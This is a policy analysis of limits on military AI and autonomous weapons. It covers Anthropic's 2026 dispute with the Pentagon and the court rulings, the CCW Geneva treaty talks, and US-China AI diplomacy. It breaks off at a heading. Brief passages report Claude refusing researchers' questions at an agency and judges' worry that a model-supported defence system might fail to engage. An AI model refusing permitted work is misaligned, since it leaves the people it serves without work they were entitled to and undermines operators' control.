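Other cases seem to involve a signatory's products. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed robot dogs with rifles at a joint exercise with Cambodia, and observers thought they looked like Unitree's. Unitree has denied selling to the Chinese army. An American company sells a robot dog with a flamethrower that apparently uses a Unitree body. Neither case proves that Unitree broke its promise, because a buyer can resell a robot or bolt a weapon onto it without telling the manufacturer. But both show that a manufacturer's promise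 about its own conduct does little to control how its robots are used once it has sold thousands of them.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The most detailed account of their later dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which draws on emails and sworn statements from both sides.

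By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. It allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Lin found that these limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked the model to do and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

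The restriction on weapons limits the integration of AI into physical systems according to how the AI is used. A general-purpose model may be too slow to steer a missile, but it could pick the target while other software did the steering. On its face, Anthropic's policy would let the military connect Claude to a drone if a person decided on each attack, but not if Claude made that decision.

### From the demand to the designation

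In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

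Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label officials normally apply to companies tied to foreign adversaries. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

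On 26 February Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month transition for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. On 3 March he issued formal designations under two laws.

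Negotiations continued anyway. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." On 2 March he had written the memorandum that justified the designation, which described Anthropic as a hostile party.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C., on 9 March. The two courts examined the same events under different statutes and reached opposite results.

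| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by 2–1 |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Possible source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Main reason for the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

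Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. She noted that Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security only days before he called it a threat. But she wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier. Her ruling protects Anthropic from a government-wide boycott but doesn't give it a right to sell Claude to the military on its own terms.

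The Washington case depended on the word "manipulate". FASCSA lets an agency exclude a supplier if there is a risk that someone may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority considered training Claude to refuse certain tasks to be manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

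Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports her view that Congress wrote the law to counter threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions. She warned that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

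The two courts also described Anthropic's power over the model differently. Lin found that the company could not alter or shut down Claude after delivery. The appeals court was concerned with Anthropic's influence earlier, during training. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court was persuaded by evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had asserted that a potential military operation would violate its terms.

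Both pieces of evidence are weaker than they sound. Lin's order identifies a similar episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. On the operation, which press reports identify as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, the order refers only to a comment an Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

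The appeals ruling could discourage companies from building limits into their products. A customer can easily break a contract term without the company noticing, so a company that takes its limit seriously would want to train the model to refuse, or fit a robot with a device that shuts it down when someone attaches a gun. The robot makers promised to explore such features. Under the majority's reading, an agency could treat such a feature as a reason to exclude the supplier, at least if the robot counted as information technology under the statute.

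### The position in December 2026

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request had emerged by late November.

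Unless that court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the wider measures, so other agencies may use Claude, and contractors may use it in work unrelated to the Pentagon.

On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, and he gave no sign of a settlement. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him saying that the Pentagon does not use Claude for "war activities". He also complained that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development, although RedState lists it among the uses that Anthropic permits.

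### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The phrase "all lawful uses" mattered so much because American law does not ban autonomous weapons as such, and the Geneva talks have not produced a treaty that does. The main specific rule is the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023.

Under the directive, autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department must test the weapons under realistic conditions, train their operators and check that their use would comply with the law of war.

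Senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. As under secretary for research and engineering, Michael takes part in the first review. The directive exempts some systems, such as supervised defences that protect a ship or base against fast attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

None of this requires a person to approve each attack. Suppose a commander sends out a drone to search ten square kilometres for two hours and destroy any rocket launcher it finds, with Claude deciding which vehicles are launchers. Because the commander chose the area, the duration and the type of target, officials could reasonably call that an appropriate level of human judgment and approve the weapon. Anthropic's term would still forbid using Claude this way.

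The directive is also a departmental policy, not a statute, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. A supplier that relies on it is trusting its customer to keep the limits in place.

### Who should decide

The government's case is mainly about democratic control. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, wrote in April that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and his department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. Voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive as they can a president. If every supplier attached moral conditions to its products, a country's army might be able to do only what the most cautious supplier allowed.

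The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk, even if it intends no harm. Katsas worried that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage". If that system were protecting a ship from an incoming missile, a refusal could kill the crew.

Amodei accepted much of the principle, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough. In a January email, he attributed the proposed restrictions to Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail in unusual situations, not to a wish to second-guess the military's expertise. An engine maker might similarly refuse to certify an engine above a certain temperature without claiming a say in where the aircraft flies.

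The judges' remarks give this some support. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called the model a "fundamental black box" and Katsas called it "unpredictable". They meant this as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Claude, but an unpredictable model might also attack the wrong vehicle, which is a reason not to let it choose targets.

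Anthropic based its position on policy and values as well as reliability. It argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and it told the court that dropping the restrictions would contradict its "deeply held values". Good enough test results should remove the objection about reliability, but the other objections could remain, so the Pentagon had some reason to doubt that better results would settle the dispute.

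Both sides could have avoided much of the conflict by ending their business relationship. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government's argument about democratic control justifies accepting that offer, but it is much harder to see how that argument justifies barring contractors from using Claude in civilian work.

### What the other laboratories accepted

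OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI says its contract allows the models to be used for all lawful purposes. The contract bars them from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's policy on this is Directive 3000.09, so the clause adds little to what the Pentagon already required of itself.

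OpenAI also said it would run its models only in the cloud, not on board weapons, and keep its own safety software running. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked, though OpenAI was a rival that had just taken Anthropic's customer. Musk's xAI had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work.

Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google disagreed with their employers' willingness to take Anthropic's place, or at least with the government's methods. Acting in a personal capacity, they filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon still found other suppliers.

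### The problem of substitution

A supplier's limit binds only while no comparable supplier will do the work. Hegseth relied on this when he told Anthropic about his many other vendors. The six-month transition suggests roughly how long he expected a replacement to take. If Michael's account in November was accurate, Anthropic's refusal had by then stopped the Pentagon from using Claude in its war work, but not from using AI there.

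The problem gets worse as the number of capable suppliers grows. Suppose five companies can provide an adequate model, and each has a 60% chance of refusing to let it choose targets. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.6^5, or about 8%, compared with 60% for a single supplier. In practice, companies do not decide independently, and seeing the government punish the first to refuse would probably make the next one less likely to refuse.

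Having no competitors would not make a company's limit safe either. If Claude had been irreplaceable, Hegseth would have had a stronger reason to carry out his other threat, which was to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act. No court has ruled on whether he could have used the Act to remove a safety restriction from an AI model. A company's limit is most secure when the government wants its product, but not enough to fight the company for it.

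Anthropic survived its refusal. It had warned that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But it raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. It could afford to lose the Pentagon's business because most of its customers are elsewhere. A small drone company that sells mainly to armed forces would find the same decision much harder.

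The robot makers' pledge is even easier for an army to get around. An army that cannot buy an armed Spot can buy a Ghost Robotics machine, or mount a gun on a robot from a dealer. The pledge may still keep some weapons away from private buyers, which was its main purpose, because they have less money and fewer engineers than an army.

A limit shared by every capable supplier would avoid the problem, but competitors who agree to refuse a customer may break competition law, and a new company can always decline to join. Rival companies signed the same White House accord, but its published promises set no limits on military use. A statute could bind every American supplier, but the president whose Pentagon rejected Anthropic's terms would have to sign it.

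## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

A treaty, unlike a company's own terms, could set the same limit for suppliers in many countries. Governments have discussed such a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, longer than they have tried to limit any other form of physical AI. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to write "an instrument", without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

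### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its specific rules are in five protocols, each on one category of weapon: fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth. States adopted the newest of the five in 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but he has published the most detailed account of the recent talks.

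The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. They decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if any one of them objects. In George Tsebelis's terms, each party is a veto player. If each had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal and they decided independently, the chance that nobody objected would be 0.99^128, or about 28%. Under a two-thirds rule, the same proposal would be almost certain to pass. In practice, governments influence each other, and many stay silent about a text they dislike because they don't want to be the only one objecting. But a large country that doesn't mind isolation can still block a proposal that every other party accepts.

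The consensus rule also applies to procedure. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, notes that many international forums settle procedural disputes by majority vote, but the CCW cannot. He quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the CCW has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible".

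A party to the convention can choose which protocols to join, so a government that dislikes a new protocol could let it pass and stay out. It may still prefer to block the protocol, because a treaty that most countries accept can embarrass a non-member, change what its allies and suppliers are willing to do, and eventually influence the customary law that binds every state.

### From the first expert meeting to a draft

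Diplomats held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014. In 2016 the parties created a Group of Governmental Experts, which consists of government delegations despite its name. In 2019 they adopted 11 guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. The principles created no new duties. At the review conference of December 2021 many states wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but the parties could agree only on more talks.

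Supporters of a treaty then began to use other forums as well. More than 900 representatives from 140 countries met in Vienna in April 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *Global majority united on multilateral regulation of AI weapons*. Officials from 96 countries attended the UN General Assembly's first meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025).

The CCW's expert group had until the end of 2026 to write "elements" of a possible instrument. The United States and Russia pushed to delete or weaken widely supported provisions, and one person familiar with the talks described the process to the Washington Post as "death by a thousand paper cuts". The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), the elements could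 form the basis of a future instrument but do not settle its legal form.

### Ban some weapons, restrict the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want a version of a two-part proposal from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the laws of war. The first part would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that target people directly. The second part would restrict all others. In the version the ICRC published in 2021, armies could use these only against objects that are military by nature, within limits of area, duration and scale, and generally where no civilians are present. A person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time.

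Three hypothetical drones show how the proposal would work. The first attacks anyone who carries a rifle. A treaty of this kind would ban it because its sensors cannot reliably distinguish a soldier from a hunter or detect that a wounded soldier is trying to surrender. The second attacks tanks but keeps learning during its missions, so its commander can't predict what it will classify as a tank next week. That unpredictability would make it illegal. The third is the rocket-launcher drone from the earlier example, which searches a limited area for two hours. It could be legal if the area contained no civilians, an operator could recall it, and tests showed that it recognised launchers reliably.

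The third drone would probably kill the launcher's crew, yet the first is not allowed to attack even one soldier on foot. The distinction depends on what the sensors look for. It has a practical basis, because a rocket launcher has no civilian use and cannot surrender, but some military lawyers will find it artificial.

The proposal defines weapons by what they do. Anews notes that some autonomous weapons use no AI at all, while many military drones leave every targeting decision to a remote operator. A treaty could nevertheless limit the use of AI in robots without mentioning AI models. One of the judges in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic called Claude "unpredictable", and a weapon would have difficulty complying with the first prohibition if an unpredictable general-purpose model chose its targets.

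### The positions of the military powers

The United States does not want a treaty. It has proposed a five-year process to write a non-binding instrument, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. At home it relies on the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The Biden administration also preferred voluntary commitments to a treaty, and in 2023 it launched a political declaration on military AI that dozens of governments endorsed. A new president might therefore make the United States easier to negotiate with but not necessarily willing to accept a binding protocol.

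Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already regulates autonomous weapons. Israel takes a similar view and has argued that autonomy can make attacks more precise. India says that a treaty would be premature and that the CCW is the right place to discuss the subject. In 2025 Human Rights Watch named these three countries and the United States as the governments that had repeatedly used the consensus rule to block negotiations.

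Their legal argument is partly right. A commander who launches a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians already breaks the law, whether or not the weapon is autonomous. But the law gives little guidance on how well a commander must understand the software, or how long a machine may search before its instructions are out of date. Eivind Vad Petersson, Norway's state secretary for foreign affairs, accepted at the Vienna meeting that humanitarian law was not an "empty room", but argued that a new treaty should clarify how it applies.

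Opponents also argue that an army that gave up autonomous drones would be at a disadvantage against one that kept them, because a remotely controlled drone becomes useless when the enemy jams its radio link, whereas an autonomous one can finish its mission. An army that kept to a ban might also be unable to tell whether the other side was cheating.

China's position is harder to classify. In 2018 it told the expert group that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. It also proposed a definition with five characteristics:

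- **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough force to kill.
- **Full autonomy:** no person intervenes or has control at any stage of the task.
- **No way to stop it:** once started, the weapon cannot be terminated.
- **Indiscriminate effect:** it kills regardless of the conditions and the target.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

In a 2022 paper, China treated a weapon as unacceptable only if it had all five characteristics it listed. Such a weapon would be of little use to any army, because it would attack at random and could not be recalled. Adding an off switch would take even the most dangerous design outside the definition. The drone that attacks anyone with a rifle would not meet the definition either, because it selects among targets and does not learn. China can therefore support a ban under this definition and keep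 developing almost every autonomous weapon it might want.

A more generous reading is that a narrow ban is easier to agree on and that states could extend it later. China's 2022 paper also said that acceptable weapons must remain under human control, although it proposed no ban on weapons that fall between acceptable and unacceptable. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told AFP that China had maintained a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

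### Rival plans for the review conference

The CCW's parties hold a review conference only every five years, so campaigners saw the one on 16–20 November 2026 as their best chance for a negotiating mandate. Governments had two main proposals for a binding protocol to consider.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft within a year. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes their plan for three negotiating sessions in 2027. The seven countries proposed no particular prohibitions but said negotiators should build on the elements from September. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee, released a slower plan that ran to 2028 but had five more days of negotiation.

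| Plan | Intended result | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Draft of a binding protocol | 25 days of talks in 2027 |
| Schialer | Draft of a binding protocol | 30 days of talks, 15 each in 2027 and 2028 |
| United States | Non-binding instrument | Five years |
| Mandate adopted on 21 November | Instrument of undecided legal form | 2027 and 2028 |

### Five days in Geneva

The conference began with a dispute over who could speak. The European Union is not a party to the CCW but has attended as an observer since 1995, and in recent years it has used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. In the week before the conference, two smaller CCW meetings were supposed to review the protocols on mines and explosive remnants. Russia refused to approve their agendas unless all observers, including civil society groups, spoke in a single segment at the end of the day. It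 also wanted a guarantee that the segment would stop if any party complained that an observer was being political. Both meetings ended without an agenda.

According to UN transcripts quoted by Løvold, Russia's delegate accused the EU of having "continued to abuse its status as an observer in this forum". Ireland, which held the presidency of the EU's Council, said the Russian terms would amount to "a prospective veto" over what observers said. The United States, Britain and Panama also objected.

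Russia repeated its objection on Monday 16 November. The conference could not adopt an agenda, and its president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, suspended the meeting before noon. According to The Straits Times, campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Much of the week's work then moved into closed informal meetings without observers. Countries that have not joined the convention also complained of being excluded. On the last day the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting.

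*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Schialer's plan had the support of a clear majority early in the week. By Thursday evening, however, all its important parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. One proposal replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and another replaced "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday afternoon a new draft offered a "framework protocol", though nobody seemed sure what that was. It would mainly "specify" and "codify" existing law, with further rules only "where appropriate".

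The talks continued overnight, past the scheduled end, and the supporters of a treaty gave up one phrase after another. They first replaced the "protocol" with an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then dropped the presumption. At about 2 a.m. they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" in the text, which no longer mentioned any prohibitions.

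Outside the formal sessions, some delegates suspected Russia of playing a two-level game, Robert Putnam's term for bargaining abroad and at home at the same time. The Russian head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to agree to any negotiations. Outsiders can rarely check such a claim, and this one is especially hard to believe because Russia's president faces little opposition at home.

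### What the new mandate allows

The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. According to Anews, it will address how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with "other possible measures". In 2028 the group is to recommend a legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. The recommendation and any protocol will again need consensus, so any state that objects can still block them.

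A mandate to "elaborate" can lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, at Russia's initiative, created a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted that convention in 2024. But the committee had a convention as its stated goal and could decide by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, and neither is true under the Geneva mandate.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", but admitted that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty. She told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews. Thöni was also pleased that the CCW had agreed on any instrument after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, described the decision as "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according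 to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

Nakamitsu is right that the conference could have ended with nothing, as the two smaller meetings had. The new mandate also goes beyond the old one, which only required the experts to write elements of an instrument. But the conference did not change the disagreement over binding rules, and the states that oppose them have conceded nothing.

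### Who blocked the treaty

Reports disagree about who was responsible for the lack of consensus. The diplomats the Guardian interviewed accused Russia of filibustering and said the Americans had been looking for a path to consensus. Another diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations. But ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) blames Russia, the United States and Israel. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia, according to HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, a compilation of AFP's reporting.

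These accounts are compatible if they describe different decisions. Russia alone held up the agenda, and the United States opposed its terms on the record. Russia also appears to have been the only country to refuse the word "negotiate" in the final hours. By then, supporters had already dropped the promise of a binding protocol, which Løvold says they did to satisfy both Russia and the United States. If Russia had accepted the 2 a.m. text, the mandate would have been stronger, but it still would not have been for a treaty.

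No one can tell from this whether the United States would have vetoed a binding protocol alone, because Russia's obstruction meant it never had to decide. The same is true of several American allies. Bot Mutiny says that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement, but it also says that European and NATO states were willing to consider a protocol. France tried to win support for a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions, which may explain part of the inconsistency. The British government's position probably owes little to public opinion, since 94% of respondents in Britain wanted a treaty to control AI weapons, according to a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one.

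### Votes without a veto

In the UN General Assembly a majority can pass a resolution over any objection. Its First Committee, in which all UN members sit, deals with disarmament and usually votes some weeks before the full Assembly. The main resolutions on autonomous weapons have passed by wide margins:

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
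| Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The United States did not vote against the resolutions of 2023 and 2024, but it voted against those of 2025 and 2026. In October 2026 Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea also voted no, while China, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained. India had voted against the first resolution but did not vote against the 2026 one.

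The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty. The 2026 resolution called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", and a government that wanted only voluntary guidelines could agree to that. Such resolutions are also just recommendations, which makes them easy to support. Campaigners counted more than 95 countries, about half of the UN's 193 members, that spoke in favour of a treaty at the November conference. Løvold cites a count of 130 countries, a clear majority, that have supported one at some time.

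Governments have also signed non-binding declarations at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The declarations cover military AI generally, including planning and intelligence. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first in The Hague in 2023. Israel attended but did not endorse it, and the hosts had not invited Russia. In Seoul in 2024, 61 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", but China declined. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China were not among them.

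In 2026 the United States declined a voluntary text on military AI, as it had declined the Paris declaration on civilian AI the year before. Opponents of a Geneva treaty often present voluntary guidelines as the realistic alternative, but removing legal force did not secure the main powers' support. The United States has been more willing to discuss military AI directly with China. During the week of the Geneva conference, American officials said that Trump and Xi had talked about human control over autonomous weapons.

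### Why the ban on blinding lasers passed

In October 1995 the same convention, under the same consensus rule, produced Protocol IV, which bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye and forbids transferring them to anyone. More than 100 states have joined the protocol, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel.

Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject of blinding lasers in 1986, and the ICRC then brought together doctors, lawyers and weapons experts to study it. The United States opposed a ban at first, and its army was developing lasers that could damage eyes. In September 1995 the Pentagon changed its policy and renounced lasers designed to blind permanently, and the protocol followed within weeks.

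The protocol's scope made it easy to accept. Armies can still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even if a laser incidentally blinds someone. They only had to give up a weapon that hardly anyone had yet deployed, so few commanders depended on it and few manufacturers earned money from it. China was already offering for sale a portable laser that could blind a pilot or an infantryman from a distance, and doctors could not repair the injury. Military planners could reasonably conclude that their own soldiers would be safer if nobody had such weapons.

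Autonomous weapons lack most of these advantages. Armies already use them, or systems close to them, in Ukraine, and expect to need many more. Autonomy also has so many uses that a broad ban would mean giving up a great deal. The prohibition on unpredictable weapons is the closest equivalent to the laser ban, because such weapons might attack the army that owns them. A protocol limited to these weapons might eventually win the support of the United States and China, but like China's definition, it could end up banning only weapons that no army wants. The rule against targeting people would protect far more civilians, but it would take a useful weapon away from armies that want it.

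The laser protocol has no inspections and depends on what a weapon's designers intended. States accepted it anyway, perhaps because cheating would have gained them little. They are likely to demand more proof of compliance before giving up a battlefield advantage.

### Treaties outside the consensus forum

When the CCW failed to ban other weapons, some governments negotiated bans outside it. In 1996 its parties tightened their rules on landmines but would not prohibit them. That October Canada invited willing governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban, and 122 signed one that December. The negotiators could adopt the text by a two-thirds vote. The United States took part but asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula, and withdrew when the others refused. Under the CCW's consensus rule, the other governments would have had to grant the exceptions or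 abandon the treaty.

Norway did the same for cluster munitions (weapons that scatter many small bombs) after another deadlock in the CCW. Its talks began in February 2007 and produced a treaty in May 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster treaty, claims that governments can negotiate a treaty within 15 months, and these two cases support her.

States could also turn to the General Assembly, where a treaty can pass without consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by majority vote a few days later. Russia and China abstained, though China joined the treaty in 2020. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had already named the Assembly as a possible forum before the November conference. Grete Herlofson, who heads the Norwegian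 Red Cross, urged Norway to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions.

About 160 states belong to the mine treaty and about 110 to the cluster treaty. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither. The treaties have still had some effect on countries that haven't joined. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, when few foreign customers remained and political opposition had grown. But the effect is limited. In 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions from its stocks to Ukraine.

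Treaties can also lose members. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the mine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack and wanted the weapons back. Any of them would have the same concern about an autonomous weapons treaty that Russia had not joined. Supporters of such a treaty would probably have the most trouble recruiting countries that expect to fight a war.

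A treaty without the main powers could still stop a firm in a member state, say Belgium or Brazil, from making prohibited weapons, and might restrict the firm's sales of components to armies that use them. But the largest AI developers and drone manufacturers are mostly in countries that would stay out. Public shaming would also be less effective than it is for landmines and cluster bombs, because violations would be harder to identify. A landmine is recognisable by its shape, and a cluster bomb leaves unexploded bomblets that can be photographed. An autonomous drone can look exactly like a remotely controlled one, and its wreckage may not show whether a person approved the attack.

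The supporters can negotiate in more than one forum. States that had signed the cluster munitions treaty stayed in the CCW, and in 2011 they used its consensus rule to block a weaker American-backed protocol that would have permitted many of the weapons they had banned. Negotiations outside the CCW could likewise run alongside its new two-year mandate. A strict text would then exist by 2028, when the CCW's parties have to decide the legal form of their own text, and governments that prefer a binding treaty would no longer have to accept whatever Russia and the United States were willing to allow.

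## The talks between the United States and China

An agreement between the United States and China needs only two governments, whereas in Geneva any of 128 parties can block a proposal. Such an agreement could also cover much of physical AI, because American companies build many of the leading models and Chinese companies make most of the humanoid robots.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Their governments set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents, and American officials later described an understanding about military decisions. These commitments are not legally binding and do not limit what a company may connect to a robot.

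### The nuclear statement of 2024

The talks started under President Biden. In November 2023 the two governments recognised a need for formal discussions on AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May. The results were "modest", according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks partly as a way to stabilise relations, much like earlier climate talks, while the United States treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

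Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the Chinese government's account contained the same commitment. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries reached before their new dialogue. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American administration.

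The statement created no legal duty, because it appeared only in each side's summary of a meeting. The two governments also gave up little by making it, because the Pentagon had already adopted a similar policy in 2022 and a leader has no obvious reason to give software the power to start a nuclear war.

Neither government can check whether the other complies, because nuclear command systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. The wording also does not rule out AI at earlier stages. Software could analyse radar and satellite data and warn a president that missiles are on their way. The president would still decide how to respond, but would have perhaps ten minutes and would depend almost entirely on the software's warning.

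### The dialogue and the incident channel

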